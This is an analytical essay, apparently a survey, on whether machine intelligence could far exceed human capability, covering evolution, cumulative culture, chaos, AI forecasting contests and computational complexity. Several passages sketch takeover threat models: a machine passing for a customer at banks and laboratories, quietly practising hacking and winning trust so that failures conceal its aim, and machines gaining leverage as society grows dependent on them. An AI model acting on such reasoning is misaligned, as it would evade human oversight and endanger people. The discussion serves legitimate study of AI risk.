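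Some sceptics argue that because intelligence made humans dominant, natural selection should have kept increasing it for as long as more of it was an advantage. Yet human brains stopped growing, and may even have shrunk somewhat since hunter-gatherer times, perhaps because more intelligence was no longer an advantage.

But natural selection favours a larger brain only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the drawbacks are large. A bigger head makes birth more dangerous. The brain already uses 15% to 20% of the body's calories, and it competes for energy with other organs and the immune system. If a larger brain led to 3% more surviving children through better thinking but 4% fewer through deaths in childbirth, it would not spread, even though better thinking was still an advantage. Childbirth doesn't limit the size of a data centre, and its owners can buy more electricity.

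Selection may also favour less intelligence than would be best for the group, because everyone can copy a clever invention but only the inventor has to supply the energy for the brain that produced it. Language may be only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, which would have given evolution little time to reorganise the brain around it. The end of brain growth is therefore poor evidence that thinking had reached its useful limit, though none of these points shows how much further it could usefully go.

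### More thinking without better thinking

Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual minds but still expects machines to transform production, because a society can make more machine minds by spending some of its output on data centres and robots, while the number of human minds depends on how many children people have. This resembles Karnofsky's argument from numbers, except that Smith's machines work for people.

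A reader objected that capital also has diminishing returns, and that AI hardware wears out and faces severe bottlenecks. Smith agreed that there is an equilibrium, but said that in the long run there would be more machinery per person. He compared this to the growth in capital since premodern times, when one person had a few tools and a couple of farm animals.

He also expects a gain from machines' ability to handle data. Sensors in a refinery could record everything the workers do, and an AI could use the records to keep suggesting small improvements. This would take speed and a large memory more than cleverness.

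Smith's most direct challenge to Chollet is his idea of "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or put into words but stable enough for a machine to exploit. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such laws. If economies or turbulent air work the same way, a group of people with ordinary software could not match the machine, because someone would have to understand each pattern and explain it to the others.

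Nobody knows how common cloud laws are. One reader noted that engineers already control many systems by using simple rules to respond quickly to deviations, and that AI has so far added only marginal benefits. Smith asked in reply why such methods had never simulated natural language. If cloud laws are common, some of the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider irreducible can be reduced. People could not discover this by studying their own failures, because a pattern too complex for anyone to see looks the same as noise.

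## The case that capability lies in environments and societies, not single minds

Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Barak and Edelman mostly dispute how far a machine's thinking could get ahead of people's. A more radical objection is that thinking accounts for only a small part of what people can do. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes using tools and other artefacts. An engineer with a workshop has far more techne than the same engineer alone in a forest, but no more intelligence. A machine with only superior intelligence would be in the same position as the engineer in the forest. Some proponents of this view stress the fit between a mind and its surroundings, and others stress what a society has learned and built.

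### Minds fitted to their surroundings

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the best-known illustration of this idea in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walks home across a beach, turning aside for pebbles and climbing small dunes at an angle. A drawing of its path looks complicated enough to be the track of an expert skier or a student's search for a geometry proof. The complexity comes from the beach, since the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there.

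Simon then proposes that the same is true of people, or at least of their thinking. He counts a person's memory as part of the environment rather than the organism. On his account, only a few built-in features of the mind limit how well thought adapts to a problem. People learn the rest and can improve it by inventing better methods.

This helps the critics of superintelligence less than it seems to, because if a simple mind with a well-stocked memory can behave in complex ways, so can a simple machine with the same memory. The ant also takes detours because it cannot see far. A walker with a map of the beach would get home sooner, but could not beat the shortest passable route. The headroom for a better planner is therefore the difference in length between the ant's path and that route.

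In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes mobile robots he built on a similar principle, with no central map or plan. Each robot runs several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and each behaviour links the sensors to the motors. The robots keep sensing their surroundings instead of relying on a stored description that may be out of date. Brooks points out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move well, but far less time to then produce reasoning. He infers that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could cope with the physical world.

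AI has developed in roughly the opposite order, with programs proving theorems before robots could tidy a kitchen. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that an agent doesn't need a body to act in a real environment, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. Much of the world's money and communication now passes through such systems, so a machine without a body could still reach much of what brings power. Someone would still have to make and move the physical goods.

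Chollet used these ideas against superintelligence in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialised rather than general, so an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, just as a human's is in being human. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and eyes in a moving head. He also says that children who grow up in the wild cannot acquire language when they return. He concludes that improving a brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not increase its output.

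Yudkowsky replies that some minds cope with many more environments than others, and he illustrates this with ways of predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one kind of coin and wrong for every other. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion, and after M heads and N tails it puts the chance of heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails this gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can learn the bias of any coin.

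A brain with built-in expectations, he suggests, may resemble a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, and so begins at 73%. Suppose it is then given a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. After 1,000 flips its estimate is still 13%, while a learner without those expectations has reached 7.1%. After 10,000 flips it is down to 7.7%. Specialisation of this kind slows learning without preventing it. The force of the octopus example therefore depends on how much experience a mind needs in new surroundings. Chollet gives reasons to think a mind needs some, but none to think a machine would need decades rather than days.

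Both sides of this debate cite the Moon landings as evidence. Yudkowsky's example of human generality is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies research on culture to AI, replies that the astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and test vehicles, and that the engineers had the budget to keep failing at building rockets until they knew enough to succeed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people can achieve their goals in very few environments. Almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or the Earth's crust. Astronauts survived on the Moon because they brought air and warmth from Earth. People are more general than octopuses because they can arrange this, but only by working together.

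In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) extends Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about irreducible error to open-ended environments. He agrees that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess and theorem proving, but he expects extra reasoning ability to bring diminishing returns with societies, markets and ecosystems. For example, no system can predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on everyone's changing feelings and circumstances.

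He also cites early tests by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did worse than people on open-ended research questions despite having plenty of computing power. Those tests were two case studies of 2026 systems, so they are weak evidence of where better reasoning stops helping. An open-ended environment also contains more untried routes to a goal, and a better thinker might find some of them.

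### How culture accumulates

In August 1860 a large expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, reached the edge of the Gulf of Carpentaria with William Wills and two others, but Burke and Wills died on the way back. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, they had copied the local people's cakes of nardoo, a fern, without knowing that the seed is toxic unless soaked in water. They slowly died of starvation and vitamin B1 deficiency. John King, the only survivor of the party, went to the Yantruwanta people, who looked after him for months until rescuers came.

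The anthropologist Joseph Henrich retells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), along with that of Arctic explorers who starved where Inuit families lived well. Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins, and the harm built up slowly, so Burke and Wills could hardly have worked out the danger by reasoning alone. They could have asked the First Peoples who, according to Museums Victoria, gave or offered help along the route. Better judgement might have saved the explorers, but only by leading them to what other people already knew.

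Henrich explains such knowledge by cumulative culture. People try new ways to prepare a food, and most of them fail. Others copy the people who seem healthiest or most successful, and they copy the whole routine because they can't tell which steps matter. When a small change, accidental or deliberate, improves the routine, later learners copy the improved version, so each generation starts with the best of what the last one did. Eventually the group has techniques that none of its members could have invented or can fully explain. Bodies change too, and *Limits to Learning* lists smaller teeth and shorter digestive systems among the genetic changes that followed cooking and left people dependent on it.

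A technique can disappear if too few people learn to copy it accurately. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and a learner gets each one right 90% of the time. Only 12% of learners get all of them right. In a group with five learners, there is a 52% chance that nobody masters the technique and it is lost when the current experts die. With 50 learners, this happens about once in 650 generations. If learners get each step right 99% of the time, even a group of five loses the technique only about once in 5,000 generations. Henrich uses this reasoning to explain why Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians after rising seas cut them off, although some archaeologists dispute his reading of the record.

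Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich apply the same reasoning to invention in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), where the "collective brain" is the whole network of people who learn from one another. New ideas mostly come from luck, small improvements and combinations of old ideas, so a society invents more when it has more people in contact, and when they copy accurately and try a variety of things. *Limits to Learning* uses Einstein as an example. His theories combined Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment, and the essay argues that somebody else would have combined them within a few years.

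### Cleverness against connection

Henrich's book contains a thought experiment that sets individual intelligence against social contact. In a population of "Geniuses", each person has a 1 in 10 chance of working out a certain invention alone, and one friend to learn from. In a population of "Butterflies" the chance is 1 in 1,000, but everyone has ten friends. A person whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. Someone lacks the invention only if they fail to work it out and also fail to learn it from every friend. If a is the chance of inventing it alone, k the number of friends and q the share of people who end up with it, then

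q = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q/2)^k

Solving for q gives the table.

| Chance of inventing it alone | One friend | Ten friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 99.9% |

In Henrich's model, 18% of Geniuses end up with an invention, compared with 99.9% of Butterflies, and he concludes that being social matters more than being smart. If everyone has ten friends, a hundredfold difference in inventiveness makes almost no difference to how many people have the invention. But these percentages measure how far an invention spreads, not how quickly new ones appear. In each generation, about one Butterfly in a thousand would come up with the invention alone, compared with about a hundred Geniuses in a thousand. Geniuses with ten friends would share knowledge as widely as the Butterflies and add to it much faster. Clever minds do worse in this model when they are isolated, but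 machines need not be isolated.

*Limits to Learning* goes further and rates the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees as "small to none", with imitation accounting for the rest. Henrich describes an experiment that offers some support. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from others. But toddlers are a poor guide to adults, and a talent for imitation is itself a difference between minds. Access to books doesn't enable a chimpanzee to read. Even if culture drove the growth of human power, only a certain kind of mind could have such a culture.

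### One machine against a civilisation

If this account of human power is right, a lone superintelligent machine would start in a weak position. *Limits to Learning* observes that even a president without supporters is not much more powerful than anyone else. The machine would have no army, no company and no courts to enforce its contracts. It would have to overcome everything people have learned and built together, which is much harder than outwitting the cleverest person. In Hirshleifer's terms, an agent with a millionth of its opponent's resources must use them a million times as effectively to have an even chance.

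That calculation assumes that civilisation fights as one side, which it rarely does. A machine could work for some people and trade with others, and only those who noticed what it was doing might oppose it. It could also use some institutions by passing for a customer, since banks, server companies and contract laboratories take orders from people their staff never meet.

*Limits to Learning* also argues that a machine could not know how to take over the world at the first attempt. Nobody has done it, so the machine would have no example to imitate and would have to learn by trying and conspicuously failing. AlphaZero wins at chess because it has practised in a perfect simulation of chess, and no such simulation of the world exists. This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on many untested steps, but it is weaker against a machine that practises the parts separately. People already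 earn money, break into computers and win others' trust, and an ordinary failure at one of these would not reveal what the practice was for.

### Machines with a culture of their own

Yudkowsky asks why arguments about tools and environment do not also prove that humans cannot be much more powerful than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees have an environment too. Henrich can answer that shared culture made the difference, but this answer leaves open whether machines could develop a better culture of their own.

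Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that no single agent can get further than civilisation has. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, took three days to surpass the skill at Go that people had built up over centuries. *Limits to Learning* replies that self-play gave the program virtually unlimited data, which most real problems do not offer. The reply is fair, but Yudkowsky's point still holds wherever a machine can generate its own practice and check the results, as it can in Go and in much of mathematics and programming.

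His other example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum. In its reply, MIRI treats this as a sign that human groups waste much of their brainpower, presumably because speech carries so little information from one brain to another. That seems right about crowds, but Kasparov had studied the recorded games of earlier masters, so his victory does not show what a mind can do without a culture to learn from.

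Chollet regards the environment, not the brain, as the present bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, with computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast. They differ on how much of the work is waiting for something other than thought. Thinking 1,000 times as fast speeds up the whole about 48 times if 2% of the work cannot go faster, but only about twice if half of it cannot. Neither measured that share, and it surely differs between writing software and testing a drug.

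Developers train language models on billions of documents, so a modern AI system would not begin like a child raised in the wild. Heylighen himself attributes the recent jump in AI's abilities to this ready-made knowledge. By Simon's way of counting, such a system carries much of the human environment in its memory. The step that Burke and Wills missed is now on a library's website, where a language model can learn it. But written culture leaves out much of what organisations know how to do, and it contains only what somebody has already found out. Heylighen thinks AI has now absorbed most of written culture. Further progress needs new observations, and he expects people working with AI, robots and instruments to collect these better than any independent machine could.

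*Limits to Learning* supports a similar conclusion with scaling laws, which are measured relations between a language model's error, its size and the amount of data it learns from. A common form is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the model's size, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. However large the model becomes, its error cannot fall below E + B/D^β unless it gets more data. The constants describe one method of learning, though, and a machine that learned more from each observation would have different ones. The formula is therefore a limit on making today's models larger, and a less certain limit on intelligence in general.

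The collective view gives its own reason to worry about large numbers of machines. *Limits to Learning* denies that a single intelligence could threaten humanity's existence but accepts that a group could. If people let a group of AI agents run part of the economy independently, the agents could develop a separate culture that outsiders could not understand. Copying a program preserves every step of a technique, so even a very small group of machines would never lose a technique through faulty learning. Henrich's account suggests that exact copying and shared learning are the most worrying of the digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list.

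Muthukrishna and Henrich count variety among the sources of innovation, so the sameness of AI copies is a handicap here, as it was for Karnofsky's argument. Developers could restore variety by training machines in different ways, but machines that think differently may also have different goals. The variety that would make a machine culture inventive could therefore make it harder for the machines to act together against people.

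A machine culture would also need time to develop, and a place in the human economy while it did. *Limits to Learning* therefore expects the danger to grow gradually. It proposes handling that danger as people have handled concentrated human power, with incentives and a separation of powers that stop any group from gaining too much. Heylighen is more hopeful and expects people and machines to form a single network, a "Global Brain", in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Such a network could still leave people dependent on its machines. Humans took many generations to lose the teeth and guts for a raw diet, but a society that left its supply chains and records to AI could forget how to run them within a single generation. The machines would then have a strong bargaining position even if none of them was more intelligent than a person.

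## Can the future be predicted much better than people predict it?

A lone superintelligent machine and a society of ordinary machines would both need to foresee the effects of their actions. Some physical systems provably can't be predicted far ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Nobody has proved a similar limit for elections, wars or economies, but tournaments now compare AI systems with the best human forecasters on questions about them.

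### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast small errors grow in a chaotic system, a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it among the disks for as long as possible. A real table has a slope and powered bumpers, which make it harder to predict.

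Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre, and strikes the surface at an angle θ from head-on. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the aim changes the angle by

dθ = db / (R cos θ)

The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ. It then travels at least L to the next disk, and by that time it is at least 2L dθ from where it should be. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new error is at least

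(2L / R) × db

If R is 2 cm and L is 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom (10^-10 m) grows by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disk can miss it completely.

More precise measurement helps, but slowly.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
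|---|---|
| 10^-4 m (a tenth of a millimetre) | 4 |
| 10^-7 m | 8 |
| 10^-10 m (an atom) | 12 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about four bounces. Below the size of an atom, this gain disappears. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, so the forecast fails after a similar number of bounces. A full quantum calculation doesn't help either, since after about a dozen bounces it gives some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the table.

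Greater intelligence could help build better cameras and launchers, and Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the eighth bounce better than people can. But anyone could trace the ball's path with a ruler and compasses if they knew exactly where it started, and thinking harder about the same measurements doesn't reveal the exact starting point.

The atmosphere is chaotic too. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. An AI weather model may find better rules for turning today's measurements into a forecast, but errors in those measurements will still affect the result. The limit applies to details, such as which days next July will be wet, so people can still predict that July in London will be warmer than January.

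### Control needs less than prediction

Heninger concludes that chaos limits how skilled a pinball player can be, because a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. Yet some people are far better at pinball than others. He explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. The 12-bounce limit therefore applies only to forecasting the ball in one part of the table, and we can't use it to work out how many points a player can score.

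The argument from chaos also fails as a general argument against superhuman skill, because it would rule out the consistent success that humans already have. People run farms, airlines and navies successfully even though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead.

Control also needs less foresight than prediction does. Suppose a player could nudge the pinball after every bounce, bringing it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The next bounce would increase the error to about half a millimetre, the next nudge would reduce it again, and the ball could stay among the disks for a thousand bounces. Without the nudges, the player would have to launch the ball within about 10^-701 m of the intended path to get the same result.

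Engineers use the same principle in experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a turbulent, extremely hot gas in place. Sometimes control needs no forecast at all. An upside-down rigid pendulum normally falls at the slightest disturbance, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough. Speed can therefore make up for poor foresight, and it is one of the easier advantages for a machine to gain.

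A controller must be able to observe the system and correct it before the error gets too large. Nobody can do this with the atmosphere, and pinball players aren't allowed to reach under the glass. In a human conflict, opponents try to counter the controller's actions. Control is therefore a good substitute for prediction mainly for those who already have some power over the system. A machine that starts with few resources would have to gain that power first.

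Chaos can also help the weaker side. Some pinball tables release extra balls once a player has used a ramp several times, and Heninger guesses that the designers want to bring the chaos back. People facing a cleverer opponent have a similar reason to make a contest less predictable, since better foresight helps less when nobody can predict far ahead. In Hirshleifer's terms, they would be trying to lower m.

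A long, exact plan that depends on a chaotic system will fail for any planner who cannot correct it along the way. For example, no planner can count on a storm over a particular port three months from now. This rules out some imagined feats of superintelligence, such as setting off a precise chain of accidents with one small push and no further intervention. Plans that avoid chaotic systems or allow frequent corrections remain possible.

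### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, which is a claim about how close trained people already are to the limit of prediction. Scott Alexander called this a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level. If it goes far beyond them, we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

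The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, are much better than ordinary ones. According to a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is a fivefold increase in range, whereas in pinball a thousandfold gain in precision adds only four bounces. The study doesn't show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be.

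Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Giving 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Easy questions improve anyone's score, so researchers have to compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

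The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing forecasting test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from data such as records of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events.

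In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that large language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute claimed likely parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

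The institute warned that the results are more consistent with a tie than with a machine lead. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead at least as large as the one observed would be quite common (p = 0.41). The institute also could not statistically distinguish entries by xAI and Google DeepMind from the superforecasters.

### What the benchmark compares

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute has to extrapolate from that round to newer questions, and it accepts that this gets less reliable over time. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently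 beat individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was particularly about teams.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. One was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and another was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Systems might also copy the crowd, because ForecastBench supplies the market price with each market question. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

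The company's own counterexample is weaker. It comes from a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's estimate dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but one outcome is weak evidence that 100% was a better forecast than 90%, because events with a 90% chance should happen nine times in ten.

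Copying is easier to examine. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on a forecasting forum, uses 423,396 forecasts on market questions that have since resolved. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Running 527 tests at once would produce some apparent winners by luck, and after a correction for this, no entrant did significantly better than the market. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat it. Dominus thinks it is fair to exempt these two from the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis.

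Dominus describes this as a test against the price that entrants saw, but the main calculation uses a price that is harder to beat. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due, then scores them against the price on the due date, which is more accurate. The table shows Dominus's figures for both prices on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect foresight.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Index |
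|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the older price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored better than the older price, although some may have been lucky or looked up a newer price. The baseline models support Good Judgment's suspicion, since they did hardly better than a constant 50% when they weren't given the price, and did worse than copying it when they were. Copying alone cannot explain the scores of Cassi's system, but the superforecasters had the price too. Both the system and the superforecasters seem to have added a little to what the crowd already knew.

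### Live contests

Testing people and machines on the same questions avoids relying on an old human baseline. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or "bots". In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It combined each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and compared the two sides on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A negative score means that the professionals did better, and zero means a tie.

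| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did. The bots caught up very quickly between mid-2025 and early 2026, but their further gain in summer was also too small to distinguish from luck. These results could mean that the bots have reached a ceiling or that they are about to overtake people.

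Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the spring cup, people had taken the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen had come third.

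The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals about how well the best people can forecast, because its human entrants may not be the world's best. Its questions also cover only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, though the author now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters.

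### Matching people and far exceeding them

If people are near the limit of prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect machines to tie with the best human forecasters. But machines on their way to a much higher level would also tie with them for a while. Only a large and lasting machine lead would show that the limit is well above human performance, and the contests so far are too small to detect some leads that would matter.

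Suppose every question were about an event with a true chance of 30%. A perfect forecaster would always answer 30% and expect a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who always answered 40% would expect 0.22. Individual outcomes vary so much that it would take about 340 questions for the perfect forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Against someone who always answered 50%, about 84 questions would be enough. Metaculus compared its teams on 99 questions in spring, and the superforecasters' record on ForecastBench's market questions covers 57. Tests of this size could detect a machine's advantage if it corrected large human errors, but they could easily miss it if the errors were ten percentage points.

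The human scores that bots are compared with may also rise as AI improves, because top forecasters now use AI for research, according to Telling the Future. A small gap between bots and professionals would then be weak evidence that the bots had reached a limit. It would show that people can keep up by using the same tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor, and Barak and Edelman, expect.

Much of the machines' advantage seems to come from gathering information. Telling the Future describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. A machine that reads far more than its rivals has a lower irreducible error, and could outperform them without reasoning any better.

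Developers can also train a forecasting system by giving it only the information available on some past date, comparing its forecasts with what happened, changing its instructions and running it again on the same questions. People cannot practise this way because they remember the outcomes. People also get few chances to learn from their political forecasts, so this practice is a reason to expect machines to improve further, although it does not show how much.

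As of the summer 2026 results, no test has shown AI meaningfully outperforming the best trained people at geopolitical forecasting, so the prediction still holds, but only narrowly. A year earlier the professionals were clearly ahead, and a bigger test could now show an AI lead that the existing tests are too small to detect.

### Forecasts that a planner needs

Forecasters in tournaments usually predict whether something will happen. A planner also needs conditional forecasts to predict what will happen if it acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Experts who spoke to Scott Alexander for the article still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these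 questions.

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner, because the condition may predict an outcome without causing it. For example, a change of government can predict a bad economy because voters may vote out a government when the economy is already doing badly. The institute is testing whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election.

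Long-term forecasts are hard to test because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Forecasters also do badly when the past is a poor guide. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, which may work poorly for a technology that is changing quickly. If a machine tried to take control of the world, there would be no close precedent, so success on ordinary questions in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence that the machine could predict how people would respond.

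Alexander suggests that a machine could make causal forecasts by estimating the outcome for every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which would be far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. Each further condition doubles the number, so forty conditions would have about a trillion combinations.

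## Does computational intractability cap what planning can achieve?

The computation needed to plan ahead grows in the same way. If an agent has b options at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d sequences of moves. The table uses b = 35, about the number of legal moves a chess player has in a typical position.

| Turns ahead | Sequences to examine |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1.5 million |
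| 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion |
| 10 | 2.8 million billion |

A thousand times more computation therefore buys about two more turns, one for each player. Ten million times more buys between four and five.

Real chess programs skip many sequences of moves. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the number of sequences it must examine to about the square root, so a thousandfold gain in computation lets it look nearly four turns further ahead instead of two. Programs also stop after some number of turns and estimate who is ahead, and a better estimate can make up for a shallower search. But the computation needed to look further still grows exponentially.

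### Hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains those where someone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks whether a round trip through a list of cities can be shorter than, say, 1,000 km. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but 20 cities allow about 60 million billion different round trips. The best exact methods avoid trying them all, but according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), they still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities, so each extra city roughly doubles the work.

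A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* says there is no viable approach to settling the question.

Planning gets harder still when the planner cannot see everything that matters. A doctor who doesn't know which disease a patient has might choose one of three tests or treatments each day, each with two possible results. A complete ten-day plan must say what to do after every series of results, so it contains 1,023 decisions, and there are about 10^488 possible plans. Unlike a salesman's route, such a plan can be too long to write down or check. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that problems of this kind are among the hardest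 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and researchers believe it is larger. Politics and war resemble the doctor's problem more than the salesman's, because rivals hide what they know and intend.

### From hard problems to weak AI

The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. He pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard. He also argued that if the effort of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself, and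 the copy would be as intelligent as the original.

Naam's argument is about how hard it is to make AI smarter. Gwern fills in the steps of a broader argument, which is about what a smart AI could do in the world:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or in similarly difficult classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
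4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. One AI would therefore change little, and all AIs together would change little too.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false.

### Good answers without perfect ones

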